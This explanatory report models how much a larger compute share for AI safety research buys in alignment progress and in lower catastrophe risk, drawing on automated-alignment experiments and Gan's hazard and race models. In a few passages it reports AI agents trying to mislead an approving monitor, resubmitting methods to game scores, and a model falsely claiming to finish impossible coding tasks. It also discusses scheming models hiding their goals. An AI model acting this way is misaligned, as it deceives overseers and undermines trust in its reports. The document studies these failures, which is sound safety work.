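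In tabletop exercises, several people play companies and governments through a crisis, so no single author makes all the choices. About 25 of these exercises informed *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought the upheaval and treaty in Steven's scenario happened a bit too fast and ended a bit too well, but he took them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's exercises. If organizers recorded how much compute players gave to alignment as their rivals caught up, they would have some evidence about how people behave under that pressure. They would still have to decide whether the alignment research worked.

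## Does a larger share buy proportionally more alignment progress?

A developer that raises alignment's share of research compute from 5 to 20 percent gives alignment four times as much compute, but will probably get less than four times as much progress. In 2026, AI agents used cheap compute to develop better training methods for ten well-understood kinds of misbehavior that already had tests. Many of the questions a developer must answer before trusting a much stronger system have no such test, so people have to judge the work, and giving the safety team more compute doesn't give it more people to do that.

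### Labor against experiments

If a developer quadruples both the AI labor and the experiment compute it gives to alignment, the mix stays the same, and progress falls short of quadrupling only to the extent that the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If it instead commits a fifth of its AI labor to alignment and leaves the experiment budget unchanged, the gain depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

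Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise their compute per worker when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. A standard formula uses σ to turn compute K and labor L into research effort F, with γ as the weight on compute:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and adding labor can raise F without limit. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labor can raise F only up to a limit that depends on the experiment budget. The table shows how much F grows when a team gets more labor but no more experiments, starting from equal amounts of each with γ at 0.5.

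| σ | 4 times the labor | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 35 |

The top and bottom rows are close to the two results that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got from the same data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each for one firm in one year.

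In the first version, K is the compute a firm uses for research. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the period, and firms increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor, which gives σ = 2.58. In the second version, K is the number of experiments a firm can run with that compute at close to the size of its newest model. Because the newest models kept growing, each of these experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

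With a fixed experiment budget, a larger share of AI labor would still produce considerably more research under the first estimate, but no extra research under the second.

Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, slightly below 1, where the inputs are complements, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

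Both estimates concern progress in algorithms, which is capability research, so applying them to alignment requires a further inference. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the newest model. Much alignment research doesn't need experiments that large. For example, a team can look for ways to make a model more honest by training a small one for half an hour. To that extent, alignment should be closer to the first version, and extra AI labor should help it more than it helps capability research. Redwood Research expects the same.

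A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's account of its weak-supervisor experiment, reports that the agents' best method made no statistically significant difference when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic had tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so this is not strong evidence that such methods fail at scale. It does suggest that alignment researchers can search for ideas with little compute but may still need much more to confirm them.

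### Ten alignment failures

The best evidence on what extra compute can achieve comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and its fellows program. The researchers had AI agents work on ten kinds of misbehavior, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), reward hacking and helping with disguised harmful requests.

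For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, described it briefly and trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code. They could not use the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers, and another copy of Claude read their code to enforce this.

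A method's score was the fraction of the gap to perfect behavior that it closed. If a model scored 0.6 on an honesty test before training and 0.9 after, the method had closed 0.3 of a possible 0.4, or 75 percent. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

The agents found methods that closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When an AI auditor tried to provoke the bad behavior in open-ended conversations, the trained models did better in almost every case.

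Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored in the same way. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

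The contest favored the agents because people submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods for a failure and learned from each score. The agents' figure is also the highest of those scores, so luck inflates it. In Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap and the humans closed 20 percent, but the human figure is the average of six people's ideas. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

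The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, not counting the GPUs that trained the small models. One person working for eight hours could cost $1,200.

The methods also lowered the models' scores for following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced capability, but their test was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too generous.

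The agents in the main experiment were much stronger than the models they were fixing, but in a takeoff each generation of AI would have to align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

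That result is impressive for 60 hours of work, but the two models were almost equally capable. They scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Sonnet 5 was also improving its score on the same kind of audit that produced the final figure, so the early model may have caught up on the audit without becoming as well aligned in general. Nobody tested whether the gains would last through the heavy training on other tasks that normally makes a model more capable.

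The tasks resemble the routine part of aligning a stronger system, where researchers already know what the bad behavior looks like and can provoke it on demand. Chen and colleagues list harder cases they didn't test. Some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them. Others may appear only when a model works for days, so each experiment would also take days.

### When nobody can score the result

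In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe what could go wrong on "fuzzy" research tasks, which have no clear standard of success. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. The main product of alignment research comes from such a task, in which someone eventually has to take all the evidence and estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of its own.

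A single study can mislead, and so can sound studies combined badly. Suppose each of ten experiments would miss a scheming model half the time. If they are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. If they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models think, all ten could miss it half the time. Researchers would see the same ten reassuring results in both cases.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, and they can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a mistake in alignment research might not be exposed until a dangerous model is released.

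All of this could happen without any AI trying to sabotage the work, and current models are not fully reliable even on tasks with scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. No cheating attempt became a reported result. However, the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it could share the agent's blind spots, a problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests in which GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 29 percent of the time.

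Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss how much compute alignment should get, but if they are right, the share matters less than the capacity to check results. Suppose a safety team's reviewers can properly check 50 results a month, and one result in ten has an error that only a careful check would reveal. If the team's compute quadruples and its agents produce 200 results a month instead of 50, 150 go unchecked, and about 15 of those are wrong. The team can either ignore the unchecked results or build on work that includes those errors.

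In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith replies that much alignment research is like ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling good work from bad. He proposes automating that part first and using it to do "a huge amount of work" on methods for checking the rest, such as ways to catch scheming or predict how a model trained on easy tasks will behave on hard ones. On this view, compute can improve checking, and the plan could fail for lack of it.

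Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, makes a more practical case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He points out that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example by having an AI auditor look for misbehavior in a new model. For less measurable work, he suggests letting models try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times. He also thinks alignment researchers will be able to follow the work of a roughly human-level AI researcher, the kind the Superalignment team set out to build, because the work is in their own field.

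In the example of the 50 checks, Leike's filter would let the team check the best 50 of 200 results instead of whatever 50 the agents produced. The larger share would help, but the gain would be much less than fourfold. Replication also wouldn't remove a mistake that every copy of the model makes. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing much of its 2025 research on supervising stronger models on them.

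The two sides therefore disagree about whether checking methods developed on problems with known answers will work on problems without known answers. If they will, a developer can use part of a larger share to review the additional research. If not, Bowkis and colleagues are right that a developer could do vast amounts of alignment research and end up confident in a misaligned model. Carlsmith's plan seems worth trying in either case, and it gives a developer a reason to put its first extra compute into checking methods.

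Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is more confident that effort matters. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He counts international coordination as part of trying, as well as spending on safety.

### Projects and people to direct them

A safety team that receives four times the compute also needs worthwhile research to spend it on, and the August study by Chen and colleagues shows how quickly inexpensive research runs out. The study had ten problems. A full 48-hour search with five agents costs $1,680, at $4 an hour for each agent and an assumed $3 an hour for its GPU. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute and moves one more percent of it to safety, the extra $100 million would pay for almost 60,000 of these searches.

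The lab could use much more compute by running longer experiments and using larger models. Twelve agents in the same study spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on all ten failures at once, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. But the lab would also need more problems with good tests, which people still have to build. Chen's team read about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand before accepting each test, and found that training against only one test didn't produce improvements that generalized.

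People also have to direct the work. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview from his time at OpenAI, Leike said that getting a lot out of automated researchers would require automating 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which the steps nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. The table assumes that people do part of each project at their usual speed, that agents do the rest, and that each waits for the other. In the table, quadrupling the agents' compute raises their speed from 10 to 40 times human speed.

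| Part of the project that people do | Speed-up with agents at 10 times human speed | At 40 times | Gain from quadrupling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 8.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 29 times | 3.1 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 39 times | 3.9 times |

Quadrupling the share therefore adds very little alignment progress while people still do a tenth of the work, but nearly quadruples progress once they do a thousandth. The first row is probably closer to alignment research in 2026. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. By that measure, the tools made each remaining person only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of Anthropic's research teams estimated that they produced about four times as much with the newest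 model. The company thinks that estimate was somewhat too high, but AI labor was probably worth more to researchers by then.

Anthropic's staff already produce code faster than people can review it, and the company reports far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue. The surplus of ideas is encouraging for a safety team that wants more compute, since it suggests that AI can supply ideas as well as labor. But Anthropic was describing the whole company and didn't say how many of the ideas concerned safety.

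Agents may also need less human help choosing a direction than they used to. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the two sets did about equally well. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, agents given slightly different, vague starting points did much better than agents given none, and agents given a detailed workflow did badly.

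People had already picked these problems, which came with scores. Choosing the next step partway through a research project is harder, and Anthropic has tested models on this using its own researchers' records. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a detour, the best model in April 2026 proposed a better next step than the researcher 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model the previous November. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, so these numbers may be somewhat off.

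If the trend continues, the shortage of people to direct research will ease before the shortage of people to check it. Leike argues that alignment researchers spend very little time on decisions that require research taste, so automating the engineering alone would let each person get much more done. According to the table, however, even a small remainder of human work eventually limits how fast research can go. A developer planning for the takeoff might do better to raise the safety share in steps, as agents take over each kind of work, than to raise it all at once and leave chips idle for lack of people.

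### Safety work that makes models more able

Some safety research also speeds up capabilities, an effect researchers call spillover. The weak-supervisor experiment is a plausible case. Suppose a weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and a strong model would reach 80 percent if trained on correct answers. If the strong model trained on the weak model's answers instead, it would reach about 65 percent with the human researchers' method, which recovered 23 percent of the gap, and about 79 percent with the agents' method, which recovered 97 percent.

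The safety score in this experiment therefore also measures how well the strong model does its task. A company could use the same method to train better models in any field where correct answers are scarce or expensive. The method hasn't done this yet, and it made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

Spillover reduces the benefit of a larger share, but not by much at the shares companies discuss. Suppose every unit of safety research also produces half a unit of capability progress. A developer that gives 20 percent of its resources to safety then makes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 units of capability progress for every 0.2 units of safety work, compared with 0.8 without spillover. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent multiplies the safety work per unit of capability progress by 4.3, compared with 4.75 without spillover. Even if safety research advanced capabilities as fast as capability research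 did, the multiple would be 4.

Spillover has a larger effect on timing. If half of the safety work also advances capabilities, a 20 percent safety share delays a given capability level by 11 percent instead of 25 percent. A plan to slow capabilities with a larger safety share, and so give people time to study the systems, would then lose more than half of the delay.

Spillover also means that a developer in a race loses less by giving more to safety. Raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent slows its capability progress by 16 percent without spillover and by 8 percent with it, so the developer might accept a larger share. But it would also have a reason to choose the safety projects that help its products most, such as methods for getting models to follow instructions or to stop cheating on coding tasks. Work with no commercial use, such as finding out whether a model is scheming, could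 then get less.

Spillover can also be negative. The fixes in the August study made the small models worse at following instructions, and a company that saw the same loss in a commercial model might not use the fixes. In that case the extra compute would produce good alignment research without making the company's models any safer.

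## How much does the risk fall when the share rises?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled how the share a lab gives to safety affects the probability of catastrophe. In his main scenario, a lab serves its customers less so that it can do more safety research early in the takeoff period, and the probability falls from 75 to 51 percent. If it starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14. Gan assumed both starting figures, so the model can't show how dangerous AI is. It is more useful for working out what a larger share achieves, when a lab should use it and where the compute should come from.

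### The model

The model follows one lab through the takeoff period, while its capability F rises from 0 to 1. The lab divides its compute among capability research (share x), safety research (share s) and serving customers (share i):

x + s + i = 1

Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, and φ(F) is how productive a model of capability F is at research. In the baseline, ε is one half, which means square-root returns to research compute. With the same compute, a model at the end of the takeoff period does research ten times as fast as one at the start. Compute doubles every six months, and the lab gives 50 percent of it to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. At these shares, which Gan calls full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

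Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ · [½ + ½·√(s/0.05)]

Here σ is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds at the usual 5 percent share. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying the models the lab has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the compute given to safety. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent therefore makes the lab learn 1.5 times as fast, and moving every chip to safety would raise that to only 2.7 times.

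The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe happens:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The h term is the danger of using a model of a given capability, which adds up for as long as the lab stays at that level. The k term is the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how much capability increases, not how fast. Safety knowledge shrinks both terms. Adding the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and 25 percent to 0.29.

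Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so Gan inferred σ from a judgment by the AI Futures Project. In the group's worked example, the risk is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under strict regulation. Gan treated the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and chose σ so that the pause lowers the risk to 40 percent. This gives σ = 0.086, so each month at the usual share lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Twelve extra months reduce the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to about 0.49. The lab's existing model is slightly dangerous during the pause, which adds about 0.02. The total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40 percent risk.

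He also assumed that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range. Progress is so fast by then that the lab crosses this half in the last three months. Safety knowledge therefore builds up for about 15 months before most of the danger arrives.

### What a larger share achieves

The simplest policy moves compute from customers to safety and leaves capability research at 50 percent, so every capability level arrives on its original date. The table shows the results for safety shares that stay constant throughout the period. The row for 14.8 percent is from Gan's paper, and the others come from applying his equations to other shares.

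| Safety share | Customers' share | Speed of safety learning | Services customers lose | Risk if 75% at full speed | Risk if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 1 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.2 times | 6% | 65% | 20% |
| 14.8% | 35.2% | 1.4 times | 11.5% | 58% | 16% |
| 20% | 30% | 1.5 times | 18% | 51% | 14% |
| 33% | 17% | 1.8 times | 39% | 39% | 10% |

Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent cuts the cumulative hazard by 48 percent in both cases. The improvement looks bigger when the risk starts at 25 percent because probability can't exceed 100 percent. As a result, differences between large hazards become small differences in probability.

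Each further point of safety compute removes less risk and takes more services away from customers. Going from 5 to 10 percent lowers the risk by 10 points in the 75 percent case and reduces the period's services by 6 percent. Going from 20 to 33 percent lowers the risk by 12 points and reduces services by another 20 percent. Services are measured by an index, not by revenue. The index grows with the square root of the compute that customers get, and a model at the end of the period is ten times as useful per unit of compute as one at the start.

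Extra time lowers the risk more than any of these shares. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper with the same calibration, models a lab that stops capability research for the first 12 months and moves its compute to safety. The risk falls from 75 to 15 percent, but every later model arrives a year late. Extra time helps this much because half of safety learning happens whatever the share, and the other half has diminishing returns.

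### Why spend it early?

A lab can lower the risk more, for the same loss of services, by giving safety a larger share of compute early. Gan limited the loss to 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. Within that limit, a lab with a constant share can give safety 14.8 percent of its compute, which leaves the risk at 58 percent. If the lab instead gives safety 26 percent until capability reaches 0.3, about a year in, and 5 percent afterwards, the risk falls to 52 percent. A twelve-step schedule starts with more than a third of the compute and drops to 5 percent halfway up the capability range. It lowers the risk to 51 percent, Gan's headline result.

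By then the cumulative hazard has fallen from 1.39 to 0.71, and in the 25 percent case from 0.29 to 0.15. Both are cuts of almost exactly half. They match because Gan produced the second case by scaling every hazard down by the same factor, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the effect is robust.

The two-stage schedule uses slightly less safety compute in total than the constant one. The lab's compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, so giving safety 26 percent in the first year and 5 percent afterwards uses about 14.1 percent of all GPU-hours in the period. Judging the lab only by its total safety compute would therefore favor the constant schedule, even though it is less effective.

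Doing alignment work early has several advantages in the model. Knowledge gained in the first month protects the lab for the whole period, while knowledge gained in the last month adds almost no protection. Customers also lose less early on, because the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful.

The biggest advantage may be an artifact of the equation for S, though. In that equation, learning depends on safety's share of compute, so the lab learns as much per month from 26 percent of a small stock of chips as from 26 percent of a stock eight times as large. Gan found that if the part of safety learning that uses compute instead grows with the square root of the lab's compute, the growth of compute no longer favors early spending, although the other advantages remain.

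A lab may also learn more from studying stronger models. By Gan's calculation, early spending remains best unless safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff period, and even that might not reverse the result. That threshold is not very high. If the cost of AI labor falls tenfold a year, as Forethought's paper estimates, the same compute provides about 32 times as much labor after 18 months. With square-root returns, that would make research 5.6 times as productive.

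The companion paper examines a similar question for a year-long pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, the best time for the pause is still the start. If half of what the lab has learned also stops applying by the end, the best time is a little after nine months. Waiting until then lowers the risk to 27 percent instead of 30. In that case, pausing too early is a smaller mistake than not pausing at all.

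### Should the compute come from customers or from capability research?

Taking compute from capability research delays stronger models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also keeps the lab's current models in use for longer, adding some danger. At the 14.8 percent share, taking a percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers.

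Raising the safety share has a hidden cost for customers, who wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for extra compute, because Gan assumes that the lab stops capability research when the takeoff period ends, which frees half of its compute. If customers can use that half, their share of the lab's compute jumps from 45 to 95 percent, and each month of delay costs them a lot. If they can't, their share stays at 45 percent and delay costs much less. The table shows the cost of one more point of safety compute in each case.

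| Where the extra point comes from | Services customers lose | Cumulative hazard removed | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.3% | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 2.1% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 1.2% | 0.041 | 0.035 |

Customers are the better source of extra safety compute in the first case, and capability research is better in the second. The two are equally good if customers' share after the takeoff period is 63.5 percent. Above that, the extra compute should come from customers, and below it, some should also come from capability research.

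Anthropic's share registration documents, which Gan quotes, contain evidence both for and against the idea that customers would use freed chips. The company reports that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so they might well do so. It also warns investors that it could have leased infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, which could happen to chips bought for training.

The 63.5 percent figure depends heavily on three things:

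- **How much a cut in research delays the lab.** If capability research has 65 percent of compute instead of 50, losing one point slows it less, and the threshold rises to 97 percent. Since customers can never get more than 95 percent, capability research should then give up compute in every case. If it has only 35 percent, the threshold falls to 47 percent.
- **How much the lab learns from extra safety compute.** If nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, taking chips from customers teaches the lab little, while slowing down gives all of its learning more time. The threshold rises to 116 percent.
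- **How quickly extra services lose value to customers.** With the baseline's square root, the threshold is 63.5 percent. With a fourth root, under which the last units are worth much less, it is 240 percent. If services lose value more slowly, it is as low as 37 percent.

The better source of safety compute also depends on how much is needed. Each percentage point taken from customers hurts them more than the one before, so once they lose about 30 percent of their services, taking compute from capability research does less harm, whatever happens to the freed chips.

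Whether extra safety compute should come from capability work or from customers depends on whether research takes more than 64 percent of compute, and real companies are close to that threshold. Serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62 and 73 percent for everything else. Based on the 2026 figure, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But "everything else" includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could still be under 64 percent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI put only about half of its compute spending into research in 2025. At that share, customers would be the better source if they could use the freed compute.

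For the baseline lab, letting capability research give up compute as well lowers the risk under the best 12-step schedule by less than one point. If research has 65 percent of compute and customers can't use freed chips, the reduction is 8.5 points, so the choice matters more for a lab like Anthropic.

### Promising a share in advance

A lab or regulator that sets a fixed safety share must do so before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tested how much this uncertainty matters by defining 13 versions of the technology and looking for one constant split that does well in all of them. If customers can use all the freed compute and lose at most 11.5 percent of their services, the best split gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers.

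In the ten versions without spillover, this split came within 0.15 points of the best split for someone who knew which version was true. More safety compute is better in all ten, and the lab can choose from the same splits in each, because a given split causes the same delay in capability and the same loss of services to customers however productive safety research turns out to be.

If safety research also advances capabilities, a lab that promises a fixed split misses a larger possible reduction in risk. Suppose each unit of safety compute does a fifth as much capability research as a unit spent on it directly. The takeoff period is then shorter and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew about this spillover could put more compute into safety and lower the risk by up to 5.9 points. The fixed split still works about as well as it does without spillover, with a risk of 59 percent compared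 with 58.

Uncertainty about safety research is therefore a weak reason to refuse a commitment, at least when the choice is among constant shares. But a constant share can't shift safety compute to the start of the period, and the 12-step schedule, which can, does almost 7 points better for the same services.

Even the best available split can leave a very high risk. The table shows what the 14.5 percent split achieves in some of the versions. Gan kept the danger of the models fixed across the versions, so the risk at full speed changes with the productivity of safety research.

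| Version | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% | Cut in cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% | 37% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% | 49% |
| Half as productive | 94% | 88% | 21% |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% | 12% |
| Safety learning grows with the lab's compute | 59% | 35% | 52% |
| Danger continues after the takeoff period | 99.98% | 99.25% | about 43% |

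### How solid are the numbers?

The relative cut in hazard hardly depends on the starting risk. Gan's range of 25 to 75 percent is high compared with the medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. With a starting risk of 10 percent, the 12-step schedule lowers the risk to 5.3 percent, which again cuts the hazard by about half.

The productivity of safety research matters far more, and it is the least supported number. Its value rests on one group's guess about a regulatory regime, which Gan translated into a pause. If the pause had lowered the risk to 30 percent instead of 40, the 12-step schedule would cut the cumulative hazard by 59 percent. If the pause had lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the cut would be 37 percent. Neither figure is extreme, and a company that gets almost nothing from its safety research would see a much smaller effect, as the table shows.

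The assumption that learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount is also hard to accept for a takeoff. At a constant 5 percent, the baseline lab learns no more per month at the end than at the start, even though it has eight times as many chips and much better AI researchers. Capability research speeds up 28-fold over the same 18 months. Safety research gets none of that acceleration, so a constant share becomes less effective as capability research speeds up, and calendar time is more valuable than it would be if AI sped up both kinds of research.

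When Gan assumes that safety learning grows with the square root of the lab's compute, the risk at a 5 percent share is lower than in the baseline, and raising the share removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk. The effect of a larger share could be greater still if AI labor also made safety researchers more productive as models improved. The baseline is probably too pessimistic here, unless human judgment limits safety research so severely that neither more compute nor better AI helps much.

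The baseline also assumes, too optimistically, that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, for example because a still-controlled AI that surpasses top experts can help align its successors. If the danger continues, the bigger share still removes over 40 percent of the cumulative hazard, but so much remains that catastrophe is still almost certain. That version exaggerates the total hazard because it adds danger without lowering the 75 percent estimate to compensate, though it shows that a proportional cut in hazard can be of little practical use.

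The paper is a preprint by a single author, who revised it in November 2026. He says that Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under his direction, and that he checked the output. Anyone can reproduce the results for constant shares from the published equations, so an error in the basic arithmetic is unlikely. The greater weakness is that the equation for S is not based on any data from real safety research.

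### How much should a society spend?

Gan's regulator takes as given how much loss of service customers will tolerate. Economists who study growth and existential risk ask how much a whole society should give up for safety in the first place. As Gan describes it, Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Jones later asked when AI progress should stop because of the risk (2024) and how much to spend on reducing that risk (2025). He ends the 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. Such a tax would raise the price of chips for both capability research and customers, so it would draw on both of the sources that Gan compares.

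*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) builds on Jones's 2016 model and finds that, under moderate assumptions, existential risk first rises with economic growth and later falls. Humanity could now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth would then raise the risk at first but lower it in the long run, because people value safety more, relative to further consumption, as they get richer.

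In these growth models, a society gives more of its resources to safety as it gets richer. In Gan's model, safety should get less compute relative to customers as the takeoff period goes on. The results differ partly because Gan gave a unit of customer services the same weight at every date, even though services grow enormously in 18 months. If customers who already had plenty cared less about getting more, as people do in the growth models, the case for spending early would be weaker. The other differences are that in Gan's model the danger ends on a known date and safety research doesn't benefit from a growing stock of compute.

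Aschenbrenner's later work with Philip Trammell, like Gan's hazard equation, separates the risk of living with existing technology from the risk of developing new technology. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive, because some risky technology already exists. Slowing down can also raise the risk in a takeoff, where it helps only if the lab learns something in the extra time. In Gan's companion paper, a lab that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of its compute takes 30 months instead of 18. If its safety research produces no knowledge at all, the slowdown raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because each dangerous model stays in use for longer.

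Carl Shulman, a coauthor of *Racing to the Precipice*, objects that Aschenbrenner treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision by a world weighing consumption against danger. A commenter relayed this criticism in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum thread about Aschenbrenner's paper. In reality, the decisions involve governments and companies that would each rather someone else paid for safety. The same objection applies to Gan's model, in which one lab does exactly what the regulator wants.

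### What if rivals respond?

The single-lab model accounts for rivals only through a deadline that lets no capability level arrive more than 12 months late. This deadline never affects the main results, because the recommended policies use less than six months of delay. The model also can't show what happens when every lab has to raise its safety share and still wants to win.

Another companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three labs with the same technology racing for a commercial prize. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Gan fitted the model so that labs that devote 5 percent of compute to safety choose to devote 50 percent to capability research, which reproduces the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk.

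He then imposed a 25 percent safety share on all three labs. If capability research had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent under the single-lab equations. Instead, the labs stop serving customers and raise capability research to 75 percent, so the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. They speed up because more safety knowledge makes each month of faster capability research less dangerous. The larger share still reduces the risk by about three quarters as much as it would have without the race.

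A real lab probably wouldn't go that far, because it needs revenue from customers and the racing labs in Gan's model don't. So the direction of the response is more believable than its size. To get the full benefit of a higher safety share, a regulator would also have to limit capability research or require labs to keep a minimum share of compute for customers.

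## What minimum shares have been proposed, and could anyone check them?

The proposed minimums for safety range from 5 percent to a third, but they are percentages of different totals, so a 25 percent minimum in one proposal is far stricter than a one-third minimum in another. The newer proposals also limit capability research, because a developer that only has to meet a safety minimum could take the compute from its customers instead of from capability research, as the labs do in Gan's race model. To enforce any of these rules, an auditor would have to find out how many GPU-hours a company used and, what is harder, what it used them for.

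### The numbers

In their 2024 paper on extreme AI risks, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By the earlier arithmetic, a third is enough if alignment needs at most half as much work as capability. But budgets cover salaries as well as compute, and "ethical use" includes a lot of work other than alignment, so alignment could get much less than a third of the compute.

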